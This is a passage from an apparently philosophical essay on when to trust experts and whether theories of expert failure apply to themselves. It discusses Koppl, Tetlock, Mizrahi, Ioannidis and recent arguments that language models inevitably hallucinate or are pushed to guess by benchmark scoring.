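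This is less surprising given that the process the veto overrules is more accurate than the veto. That process keeps 95 sound conclusions and drops 855 defective ones, so it is right in 950 cases. A 92% success rate isn't a good reason to defer when the alternative is more accurate. Agolli also acknowledges that existing research doesn't establish that any current AI system works like the one in the example.

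Agolli proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*. When the self-assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep, the agent should examine the conclusion further but needn't withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The rejections still help the agent decide which conclusions are worth checking. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are defective, compared with one of the 39 that it approves. A self-assessment that had learned to approve whatever the agent kept would lose this information.

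The director can treat a critic's objection in the same way. If she says an expert's report is wrong, her good general record at judging reports may be a reason to check the report before acting on it. To let her overrule the expert, he would need to know how often she is right when she rejects a report and the expert stands by it.

### Deferring to experts

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that people who disagree with experts should sometimes trust their own judgment. He thinks a field can go wrong in predictable ways. Decision-makers may gain nothing from being right, they may be unable to learn what others know, or the system may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. The bank loosened it in 2013 under a new governor, and Yudkowsky counts the economic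 growth that followed as evidence that he was right. He expects a careful person to pick the right side in a dispute among experts quite often, but to improve on all of them only rarely.

His reason for disagreeing with the bank meets the condition of relevance, since he didn't share its officials' incentives. But if he inferred that their incentives were bad from his view that their policy was wrong, he couldn't then use those incentives to support that view. Equal access is also a problem, because many people outside the bank had no stake in its decisions either and agreed with it. One success also isn't much of a track record, especially when many other things affect a country's growth.

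Gregory Lewis defended the opposite view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). On his strong version of modesty, people should find the experts best placed to answer a question and believe what those experts agree on, whatever they themselves think of the arguments. If the experts disagree, people shouldn't be confident of any answer. Experts have usually spent more time on the question and faced more criticism, and there are many of them. The findings of Pronin and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves exceptions are often wrong. But even if people generally overrate themselves, a particular person may have good evidence that she is an exception.

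The number of experts matters less if they copy each other. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two experts believe a claim $H$. Goldman shows that the second expert's agreement adds support only if

$$P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H) > P(Y \mid X \text{ and not-}H),$$

which means that, given the first expert's belief, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's blind followers agree with him either way, so a thousand of them add nothing. Levy notes that scientists have good reasons to rely on each other all the time, and that it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. The critic who complains of groupthink may therefore be right without being able to show it.

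The two sides also disagree about whether someone may consider an expert less reliable because of the opinion in dispute. Strong modesty forbids this, since people could otherwise dismiss every expert who disagreed with them. Under Christensen's similar principle of Independence, a person assessing a challenge to a belief shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind that belief.

Opponents find this restriction arbitrary. Suppose the director considers two consultants equally good at choosing warehouse sites, and then one of them recommends a site because a pendulum swung towards it on the map. He would not have ranked her so highly if he had known she used pendulums, and it would be odd to ignore her method just because he learned of it from her advice about this site. A defender of Independence can agree, because the director's reason for distrusting pendulums doesn't depend on which site is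 best. The two sides disagree about cases where his only complaint is that she chose the wrong site.

David Enoch argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that a person in this position demotes the expert because the site is bad, and that his belief is how he takes account of that reason. This answers the charge that he favours his own opinion just because it is his. But the consultant can defend demoting him in the same way, so the argument doesn't help anyone else decide which of them is right.

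Bayes' rule suggests a compromise in which the director may think less of a consultant because of her answer, provided he also becomes more confident in that answer. Suppose he is 95% confident, from his own inspection, that a site floods, and a consultant says it doesn't. He thinks it equally likely that she is right 90% of the time on such questions and that she is only guessing, and so right 50% of the time. After hearing her, he should lower his credence that she is the better sort of consultant from 50% to about 22%, and raise his credence that the site is dry from 5% to about 11%. If five such consultants independently said the site was dry, he should be about 78% confident that they were right.

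So he moves in the same direction whether or not he chooses modesty, but how far he moves depends on whether he was entitled to his initial 95% confidence. He can defend that figure if he got it from seeing water on the floor, but if he got it from a theory that consultants choose bad sites, he is assuming what he needs to show.

Yudkowsky advises readers to test their judgment with experiments and bets. People who want to overrule experts should keep a separate record of the questions on which they and the experts disagreed. Someone who agreed with the experts on 95 of 100 questions may have an excellent overall score, but only the other five bear directly on whether to trust her over the experts, and five are too few to show much.

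## Theories of expert failure tested on themselves

The consultant is invented, but real scholars have published theories much like hers about groups they belong to. Roger Koppl, an economist, thinks experts fail most where they have a monopoly. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks an expert's word is weak evidence because experts do barely better than chance. John Ioannidis, who studies medical research, argued that most published research findings are false. Each blames something different, so their theories fare differently when applied to the scholars themselves.

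### Koppl on monopoly

In *Expert Failure*, Koppl (2018) argues that experts are ordinary people, and that licensing rules and government jobs often protect them from competition and from the consequences of their mistakes. He defines an expert as anyone paid for their opinion, which leaves open whether the expert knows anything. He explains why in his reply to the *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure*. If expertise made someone an expert, theorists would have to sort true expertise from false, and everyone would count as an expert, since each person's place in the division of labour teaches them things others don't know.

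Experts fail, on this account, partly because they respond to incentives and partly because they see only a small part of the world. Koppl calls the second problem "synecological bias". As Giampaolo Garzarelli and Lorenzo Infantino explain in the symposium, it can mislead even an honest expert who has every incentive to be right. Koppl's remedy is to have more experts and make them genuine rivals. He therefore classifies arrangements by whether experts compete and by whether they decide or only advise:

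| | Expert has a monopoly | Experts compete |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | "Rule of experts", such as central-bank monetary policy. Highest chance of failure | "Quasi-rule of experts", such as school vouchers |
| Client decides | "Expert-dependent choice", such as religion in a theocracy | "Self-rule or autonomy", such as product-testing magazines. Lowest chance of failure |

Some of his evidence comes from cases, such as that of a British agency that asked three times for an expert opinion on a parent's fitness before it got one that suited its apparent interests. Having several experts was no protection there, because the agency could choose which opinion to use.

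Koppl also wants to test arrangements in the laboratory, as the economist Vernon Smith did with auctions. Smith's work compared auctions in which the price rises with auctions in which it falls, and the rising kind did better at getting goods to the people who valued them most. Koppl and his colleagues have similarly argued from experiments that well-designed redundancy could reduce errors in forensic science. Suppose a laboratory misreads one sample in ten. If three laboratories examine every sample and the court goes by the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of them err:

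$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

This reduces the error rate from 10% to about 3% if the laboratories' mistakes are independent. They may not be independent if the police tell all three laboratories whom they suspect.

Koppl's theory clearly applies to Koppl himself. A university employs him for his opinions, and he has the limited outlook that he attributes to every expert. He accepts this and calls it the "anthill problem". He writes that social scientists look down on society as if they were higher beings watching ants, when they are ants themselves. So he meets the weak form of reflexivity.

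It is harder to say how much of Koppl's theory holds up when applied to his own work. In a passage quoted on Cafe Hayek, he says that a discipline gives its experts both ready-made problems and ready-made solutions. Economists learn to look for monopolies and recommend competition, and Koppl, an economist, traced expert error to monopoly and recommended competition. A psychologist might have blamed the same forensic mistakes on poor training, and a laboratory manager on the budget. Koppl could still be right, but his theory gives readers a reason to consider rival explanations before accepting his.

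Koppl faced some rivals in the symposium, though mostly friendly ones. The journal focuses mainly on the classical liberal tradition, and in his reply Koppl thanks several contributors for years of help. Still, Richard Langlois disputed the book's treatment of corporate power, and James Wible defended the value of credentials, which Koppl thinks tend to give professions monopoly power.

Koppl's own book falls in the corner of his table with the lowest chance of failure, since he only advises and his readers can consult other theorists. If a government made him its only adviser on licensing and did whatever he recommended, he would move to the corner with the highest chance. But the table ranks arrangements without giving error rates, and the lowest rate could still be high. Koppl points out that when ideas compete, people who want magical thinking find someone willing to supply it. Readers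 who already dislike government experts might choose a theory of expert failure for similar reasons. His theory therefore meets the strong form best as a comparative claim, for instance that a certain group of experts would make fewer mistakes if it had rivals. Other people can test that claim without taking his word for it.

Wible thought the book's real contribution was to show that people should always keep a reflexive attitude in mind. Koppl asks which people Wible means. Koppl agrees that experts should be humble and everyone else sceptical, but he regards this as wisdom rather than social science, because it doesn't predict when experts will fail or suggest how to prevent it. He also doubts how far people can listen to each other without deceiving themselves, so he can hardly offer his own humility as a reason for others to believe him.

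Wagner (2019), another contributor, sees no simple way to make experts the servants of ordinary people. He quotes Koppl's hope that readers will "value expertise, but fear expert power". Koppl's theory is easier to apply to itself than the consultant's because it doesn't treat an expert's opinion as worthless. Koppl asks readers to worry about experts who can impose their opinions, which he has no power to do himself.

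### Turner's objection

Stephen Turner's contribution to the symposium raises a problem that more rivals wouldn't solve. To say that a whole profession is wrong, a critic needs an opinion about what is right, and that opinion depends on others, including opinions about which methods and people to trust. Turner compares this to the old joke in which the earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on without end.

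Koppl agrees, and admits that he has no scheme for detecting massive error. He thinks even logic has a version of the problem, and retells Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that the conclusion follows from the first two. The Tortoise then demands another premise to connect all three to the conclusion, and the list never ends. Koppl hopes that laboratory tests and an end to professional licensing would make massive error less likely, but he doesn't claim they would eliminate it.

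The objection weakens some of Koppl's evidence more than the rest. He lists both state eugenics programmes and central-bank monetary policy as examples of the rule of experts. Few people now doubt that eugenics was a failure, but economists still disagree about how well central banks have done. To count monetary policy as a failure, Koppl has to take a side in a dispute among experts, and readers who take the other side will find less support for his theory.

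Turner also explains why competition may not be enough. Clients who can't judge an expert look for a certified one, and professions want to exclude impostors, so experts go through training that teaches them all much the same thing. Ten consultants with the same training could compete fiercely for the director's business and still share a mistake.

Turner's claim can be applied to itself without contradiction. It is an opinion too, but he never said that he stood outside opinion. It is a problem only for someone who uses it to show that massive error is common, since that person would need a way to recognise the errors.

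I think the objection is also much weaker for some questions than for others. In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose the right answer in advance. People can wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Supporters of two rival parties may disagree about almost everything and still agree on who won the election. Theorists should therefore use such questions if they want a count of expert errors that both sides will accept.

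### Tetlock's forecasters

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them over about two decades. Many of his questions offered three outcomes, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. He compared the estimates with what happened and with the estimates that simpler methods would have given.

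On average, the experts scored about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Statistical models did considerably better. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and outcomes they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time.

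A score no better than the chimpanzee's doesn't mean that an expert knows nothing. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes half the time, when guessing would succeed a third of the time. But she always gives her favourite an 80% probability and the other two 10% each. One common way to score her is to add up the squared differences between her probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better:

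- When she is right, she scores $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.06$.
- When she is wrong, she scores $0.8^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.46$.
- Her average is 0.76, while the chimpanzee, with a third on each outcome, always scores about 0.67.

The forecaster loses to the chimpanzee because she is too confident. Her forecasts are still useful to a reader who knows from her record how much to discount them. That reader could lower her 80% to 50%, divide the rest equally between the other two outcomes, and score about 0.63, which beats the chimpanzee.

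Tetlock also found large differences among the experts. He used Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs and those who combine many small ideas foxes. The foxes forecast better, which is some reason to be wary of anyone who explains all expert failure by a single cause. But Tetlock tested predictions about world affairs, not theories about experts.

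Applying Tetlock's finding to Tetlock himself does little to discredit it. He is an expert, but his main result is a count of past forecasts, checked against public events. He did have to choose the questions and the scoring method. To answer complaints about these choices, he recalculated the scores with allowances for hard questions and for forecasts that nearly came true. These adjustments narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but mostly didn't close it.

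In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner complain that people have turned the joke about the chimpanzee into a claim that all expert forecasts are useless. The experts did best on questions about the following year, and their accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away. So the same experts could be worth consulting about next year's election but not the one after.

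### Mizrahi's argument against expert opinion

Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, draws a much broader conclusion from Tetlock's result and several others. His argument has two premises:

1. An inference from "an expert says that $p$" to "$p$" is weak unless the expert's saying so makes $p$ significantly more likely to be true.
2. Research on expertise shows that it doesn't.

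He applies this only where nobody yet knows whether $p$ is true and the expert's word is the only reason to accept it. He counts agreement from other experts and evidence for $p$ as separate reasons, and thinks people mistakenly give the expert the weight those reasons should have.

To support the first premise, Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. People probably wouldn't, but a twelve-hour watch can show 720 different times, so this one would do far better than guessing, as did the consultants who chose warehouse sites. Mizrahi moves between asking whether an expert's word makes a claim more likely than it was and whether it makes the claim more likely true than false. The watch's reading makes a given time far more likely than it was, but only slightly more likely true than false.

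His second premise has a similar difficulty, because the studies he cites compare experts with different things. Only some of them compare experts with chance:

- Doctors in charge of elderly patients predicted their wishes about end-of-life care no better than interns did. This could be true even if both groups were usually right.
- A physician's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong enough to cause significant harm. That leaves eleven chances in twelve that it isn't, which is nothing like tossing a coin.
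- Tax returns prepared by professionals are more likely to contain errors than other people's. But people with complicated taxes may be the ones who hire professionals.
- Emergency staff at Cook County Hospital correctly diagnosed 75% of the heart attacks among patients with chest pain when they used their own judgment, and 95% when they followed a decision procedure.

The hospital's figures support Mizrahi's advice to use a procedure where a good one exists, but not his claim that experts barely beat chance. Mizrahi gives the rate for guessing as "roughly 50%", but where Tetlock's experts did no better than chance, chance was often one in three.

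Mizrahi's *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* (2016) adds some studies that fit his claim better. In one, clinical neuropsychologists failed to detect adolescents who were faking brain damage, although the adolescents had been told only to be convincing. In another, experts were significantly worse than non-experts at predicting how well beginners would do at tasks such as assembling a LEGO set. But people who know a task well may find it hard to imagine not knowing it, so the second study is a poor guide to how well experts answer questions in their own field.

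### Seidel's charge and Mizrahi's answer

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, objects that Mizrahi generalises from hard cases. Experts do more than predict, and a historian who says when a war began is much more likely to be right than one who says when the next war will start. Seidel adds that Mizrahi's studies come mostly from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many factors interact, and that physics and chemistry might be different. Mizrahi answers that his studies also include diagnoses and decisions, and that Seidel has to say which fields are special and why.

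Both objections concern how far the evidence reaches. Seidel also argues that radical doubt about experts undermines itself. He compares Mizrahi to someone who learns from another person's testimony that his senses are unreliable. That person had to hear or read the testimony, so he relied on his senses to conclude that he shouldn't rely on them. According to Seidel, Mizrahi likewise relies on experts to show that experts are unreliable. Mizrahi did no experiments himself, and wrote that he didn't need to because others had "done the hard work already".

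Seidel thinks Mizrahi's argument relies on the word of experts, though less obviously than if it simply said that experts are unreliable because experts on expertise say so. He illustrates this with one of Mizrahi's own examples. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Mizrahi says that they were wrong and that other experts couldn't repeat their results. Seidel asks how Mizrahi knows this, and suggests that he took the other experts' word for it. If their expertise didn't matter, the argument should work just as well with randomly chosen people, but nobody would give up on cold fusion because randomly chosen people had failed to produce it.

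Mizrahi replies that he accepts the results because they came from properly conducted experiments, not because experts reported them. He distinguishes trusting someone to follow a procedure from trusting their judgment. A patient can trust a doctor to carry out an examination correctly and still want a second opinion on the diagnosis. Likewise, Mizrahi needs researchers to have randomised and blinded their studies properly, but he doesn't need their opinions. He adds that he used the cold fusion story only to illustrate his argument, not as evidence for it.

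The reply is a claim to a principled exemption, and it partly succeeds. A researcher who reports that 60 of 100 forecasts failed is stating a finding rather than giving her opinion on an unsettled question, and Mizrahi's conclusion was only about such opinions. His readers can also look up the studies, so he isn't asking them to believe him because he is a philosopher.

But most procedures depend on judgment somewhere, as the consultant's count did. In the cold fusion case, a failed replication counted against Fleischmann and Pons only if the experiment had been set up properly, and it took expertise to tell. Seidel claims only that radical scepticism is "virtually impossible", and concedes that scientists might in principle gather such evidence without relying on experts. So his charge shows how much expertise Mizrahi has to accept before he can begin his argument, but not that Mizrahi's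 conclusion is false.

Seidel and Mizrahi catch each other relying on experts more than once. To show that economics is special, Seidel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who called economic predictions "notoriously unreliable". Mizrahi points out that this is an appeal to expert opinion, and that Sen may not be the right expert, since the reliability of economics may be a question for philosophers of science.

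Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thinks that Seidel and Mizrahi argue at cross-purposes because they mean different things by "expert" and "opinion". If Mizrahi's claim covers only an expert's bare opinion on an unsettled question, Hinton finds it far less controversial but also rather uninteresting. Seidel agrees in his reply, *The Real Struggle* (2016). On this narrow reading, Mizrahi can apply the claim to his own case without undermining it, since his case rests on something other than bare opinion. But most people who consult a doctor know that she has evidence and that other doctors would say much the same, so the narrow claim gives them little reason to trust her less.

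A later critic, Botting, challenged the first premise instead. According to Mizrahi's *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, Botting denies that an appeal to an expert is strong only if the expert is reliable. Mizrahi defends the premise and repeats his own argument.

One concession Mizrahi made to Seidel causes him more trouble than Seidel's main charge. In 2013 Mizrahi cited a claim that researchers reject about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals within a few years. In 2016 he agreed that this is no evidence against expert opinion, because published findings usually come from experiments and observations. But his own evidence also consists of published findings. If two-thirds of findings in good journals don't last, relying on a procedure instead of expert opinion isn't as safe as he needs it to be. The figure may not apply to research on expertise, and Seidel notes that revision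 is normal at the frontier of a science, but Mizrahi still can't take the reliability of published research for granted.

### Ioannidis on published research

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) offered a general reason to doubt published findings. He defined a research finding, roughly, as a relationship that reaches statistical significance, such as a link between a food and a disease. A result usually counts as significant if data at least that extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when no such relationship exists.

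Suppose a field tests many hypotheses. Let $R$ be the number of true ones divided by the number of false ones, $\alpha$ the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive, and $\beta$ the chance that a test misses a true one. The share of positive findings that are true is then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha},$$

where PPV stands for positive predictive value. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if $(1-\beta)R$ is greater than $\alpha$.

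Ioannidis then added bias. Let $u$ be the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, perhaps because they tried several analyses and published the one that worked. One of his examples is a large exploratory study in epidemiology, with $R = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $u = 0.3$. Suppose the field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true:

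1. The tests detect 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and miss 20.
2. They wrongly support 50 of the 1,000 false ones, and the other 950 come out negative. Without bias, 80 of 130 positive findings would be true, or about 62%.
3. Bias turns 30% of the negative results into positive ones. This adds 6 true findings and 285 false ones.
4. The field now has 86 true findings and 335 false ones, so about 20% of its positive findings are true.

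The formula is exempt from Ioannidis's criticism because he didn't get it from a significance test, and a reader can check the algebra without trusting him. This exemption is principled, and it covers anyone else's algebra too. But the formula alone doesn't imply that most findings are false. To reach that conclusion, Ioannidis needed values for $R$, $\beta$ and $u$ across a great deal of research, and he mostly chose plausible values instead of measuring them.

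In the example above, most positive findings are false once bias exceeds about 3%. In a field where half the hypotheses are true, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, most positive findings are true at any level of bias below 100%. So the title's claim that most findings are false depends on what proportion of the hypotheses scientists test are false, which is very hard to find out.

Ioannidis's own list of causes also gives readers reason to be careful with the numbers he chose. He says findings are less likely to be true when methods are more flexible, researchers have stronger interests or prejudices, and more teams are chasing the same result. He had a good deal of flexibility in choosing his numbers, and a paper that found most research to be sound would have attracted less attention. Weak reflexivity therefore applies to his title but not to his algebra. The title's claim could still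 be one of the true findings, so it isn't self-refuting.

Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland made the main statistical criticism in 2007, objecting that the model treats all significant results alike, although some are far stronger evidence than others. If we count only results in the example without bias that would occur by chance at most once in a thousand times, then under typical assumptions about the data, about 31 of the true hypotheses would pass and only about 1 of the false ones. About 97% of these findings would therefore be true, but the model gives them the same 62% chance of being true as findings that barely reached significance.

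Goodman and Greenland also objected that the model's result comes mostly from its bias term. With $u = 0.3$, even tests that never missed a true hypothesis would raise the share of true findings only from 20% to 23%. Someone who assumes that much bias has nearly assumed the conclusion. They agreed that medical findings are often less certain than readers think, but they denied that the model proved most of them false.

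Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek (2014) collected p-values from the abstracts of papers in five leading medical journals and estimated that about 14% of the positive results were false. Ulrich Schimmack and František Bartoš (2023) used a different method on clinical trials and estimated 13%. Both figures are far below one half, but they come from major journals and depend on assumptions about how researchers select what they report. Ioannidis rejected the first estimate, partly because abstracts tend to contain a paper's most favourable results.

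Psychology looked worse. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, nearly all of which had originally reported significant results, and only 36% of the repetitions reached significance. A new study can miss a real effect, so the other 64% weren't necessarily false, and whether most of the original findings were true depends on how many real effects the new studies could detect. Assuming a false finding has about a 2.5% chance of being repeated successfully, about 38% of the original findings were true if the new studies could detect 90% of real effects, and about 58% were true if they could detect only 60%.

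These estimates are also published research, so Ioannidis's doubts could apply to them. But the psychologists chose their methods in advance and reported both failures and successes, which removes much of the flexibility he criticized. By his theory, their result deserves more trust than the typical finding. A reader can accept it and still be unsure what it implies about psychology, let alone about medicine.

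### Comparing the theories

| Theory | Does it apply to its author or method? | What is still credible afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Koppl | Yes. He sells his opinions and has an economist's outlook | That particular experts would err less with rivals, where tests support it |
| Mizrahi | To his bare opinions, and to his evidence wherever it depends on experts' judgment | That an expert's word alone is weak evidence on questions where experts have a poor record |
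| Ioannidis | Not to the formula, but his causes of error could affect the numbers he put into it | The formula, and his warning about small or flexible studies |

Koppl does best on the weak form, because he explicitly says that he shares the limited outlook of the people he describes. This helps him little with the strong form, since admitting to a limited outlook doesn't widen it. Ioannidis says less about himself, but his readers don't have to rely on him as much because they can put their own numbers into his formula. Goodman and Greenland used the same algebra to show what was wrong with his conclusion.

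Mizrahi's theory has the most difficulty, mainly because it is so general. If he claimed only that political experts are poor at forecasting events several years ahead, he could cite Tetlock without doubting him, since Tetlock's count of past forecasts isn't a political forecast. But he extends the verdict to experts in general, which includes the people who designed and ran the studies he cites, so he needs the distinction between judgment and procedure to exempt them. The evidence would also have supported the narrower claim better.

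## Claims that AI systems are unreliable

Suppose the director gives up on consultants and considers having a language model write the company's reports. An engineer advises against it because language models make too many mistakes. This time the deputy can't reply that the engineer belongs to the group she is criticizing. The engineer's verdict is about AI systems and she is a person, so it doesn't automatically apply to her own advice.

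It can still come back to her in three ways:

- *Shared cause.* She blames the mistakes on something that also affects people.
- *AI evidence.* An AI system produced or graded the evidence she relies on.
- *A faulty test.* She marks AI systems down for wrong answers, but the test she uses has wrong answers of its own.

Weak reflexivity covers her if the cause of the systems' unreliability also affects people, or if her method depends on AI. Only strong reflexivity covers a faulty test, because it requires her to meet the standard she enforces even if she has nothing in common with the systems she tests. If none of these three conditions holds, applying her claim to herself adds nothing, and the director can judge her evidence as he would judge a report on forklifts.

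### A proof that language models must make mistakes

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. They avoid the question of what makes a statement true by working in a "formal world", where a function $f$ gives the one correct answer to every question. They define a trained model as any program that always stops and gives an answer. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question that it answers differently from $f$.

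The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor:

1. Take any collection of models that a program could list, and list them as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, counting each stage of training as a separate model. List all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$
2. Choose $f$ so that the correct answer to $s_0$ differs from what $h_0$ answers, the correct answer to $s_1$ differs from what $h_1$ answers, and so on.
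3. Every model is now wrong at least once. For example, $h_7$ is wrong about $s_7$.
4. To get infinitely many mistakes, choose $f$ so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Then $h_7$ is wrong about $s_7$ and every later question.

No program can list all the programs that always stop, so for models in general, Xu and colleagues consider each model separately and choose a different $f$ to defeat it.

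The proof shows that each model would be wrong about some possible set of correct answers, but the director wants to know about warehouses. Xu and colleagues connect the two by saying that the formal world is part of the real world, which isn't enough to show that a model is unreliable about warehouses. A pocket calculator is also a program that always stops, and it "hallucinates" relative to a function $f$ that gives 12 as the correct answer to 5 + 6, but this is no reason to trust calculators less.

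They also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. When $n$ is 40, there are about a trillion strings. Neither a consultant nor a model whose running time grows too slowly with the length of the question can list them all.

As the calculator example suggests, the proof uses nothing specific to language models. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's answers are computable, but if they are, there is an $f$ that defeats each of the proof's three authors. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) goes further and describes hallucination as an intrinsic property of "learning agents", which would seem to include its own authors.

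So the cause may well be shared, but this does little to weaken the case for the theorem. Its authors must be wrong about something, but that is hardly a reason to think they are wrong about this. Readers can also check the four steps themselves, so they don't need to know how often the authors are right in general. Readers can make mistakes too, but everyone who checked this short proof would have to miss the same error.

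Self-application is a bigger problem for advice that Xu and colleagues draw from the theorem. They say that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as databases and human control. They explain that a database takes a model outside the theorem's scope by supplying facts about $f$ beyond the training examples. A human supervisor can help in the same way, but only if she knows something relevant that the model doesn't. If her answers are computable, being human does not otherwise exempt her from the theorem. The engineer therefore can't use the theorem to show that the director should prefer a person's report to a model's.

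Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of the theorem but deny that it explains any practical failure. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose half of all users ask the first question on the list, a quarter ask the second, an eighth ask the third, and so on. A model that is wrong about the twenty-first question and every later one would then give a wrong answer to only about one user in a million.

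Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm, with enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be, can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that if a model often hallucinates, the fault lies in its data or its algorithm. Existing models may still make many mistakes, since "enough" data may be more than anyone has. But given this result, an engineer who wants to show that models are unreliable has to measure how often they go wrong.

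### Guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for causes that would explain how often models go wrong. They begin with *pretraining*, in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text, producing what they call a base model. They compare two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Generating is at least as hard, because a model that produces only valid statements has in effect sorted them already. Their bound is

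$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the base model produces errors and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate when someone uses its probabilities to sort statements. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

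For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, sorting correct dates from wrong ones is no better than chance. Then $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is close to one half, and the bound implies that a base model that names a date will nearly always be wrong. A related result implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

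This cause applies to people much less than the one in the diagonal argument does. Someone who has never read a stranger's birthday can say that she doesn't know it. A model can do the same, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else.

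Why, then, do models still guess after developers have trained them further to be helpful and accurate? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. Students guess in exams for the same reason. The authors propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected score of

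$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

The paper gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2, but it should be 3. Readers who take that figure on trust will copy the mistake, but it doesn't harm the proposal because the formula gives the correct value.

The choice of score also affects what "unreliable" means. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini appeared to beat a small GPT-5 model on accuracy, but it abstained less often and answered three quarters of the questions wrong. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers only 30 and gets 27 right. The first has the higher accuracy, 50% against 27%, but the second is right 90% of the time when it answers. The 90% figure is the one that matters to a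 director deciding whether to believe an answer from the second model.

People are plainly rewarded for guessing too. A columnist who writes that she doesn't know whether AI is reliable will probably attract fewer readers than one who is sure that it is or isn't. If she blames the models' errors on tests that reward confidence, weak reflexivity applies to her column. It has less force against Kalai and colleagues, because anyone can check their mathematics. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which would presumably like hallucinations to be curable. This is an ordinary conflict of interest rather than a reflexivity problem, because their theory is about how tests are scored and doesn't cover the influence of employers.

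Accounts of the result differ on whether hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls inevitability a misconception, because models can abstain. But Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, as saying that hallucinations are inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset. The two statements are compatible if Vempala means models that have to answer. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes unwarranted guessing, which developers can address.

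An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) depends on an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that they count a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the collection of documents the model is meant to imitate. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces any statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By this standard, a model that discovered a new theorem would be hallucinating, and so would Kalai and Vempala if someone judged their proof against the mathematics published before it. The definition is still useful for studying imitation, but a critic who quotes a hallucination rate based on it hasn't shown that the statements are false.

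### Transitive expert error

The engineer might instead apply a theory of human error to AI. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) starts with experts who apply their reasoning to a field that resembles their own but works differently. Mars calls this "transitive expert error" and claims that such experts do worse than novices, because novices are cautious when a problem looks unfamiliar, while the experts recognise a pattern and feel confident.

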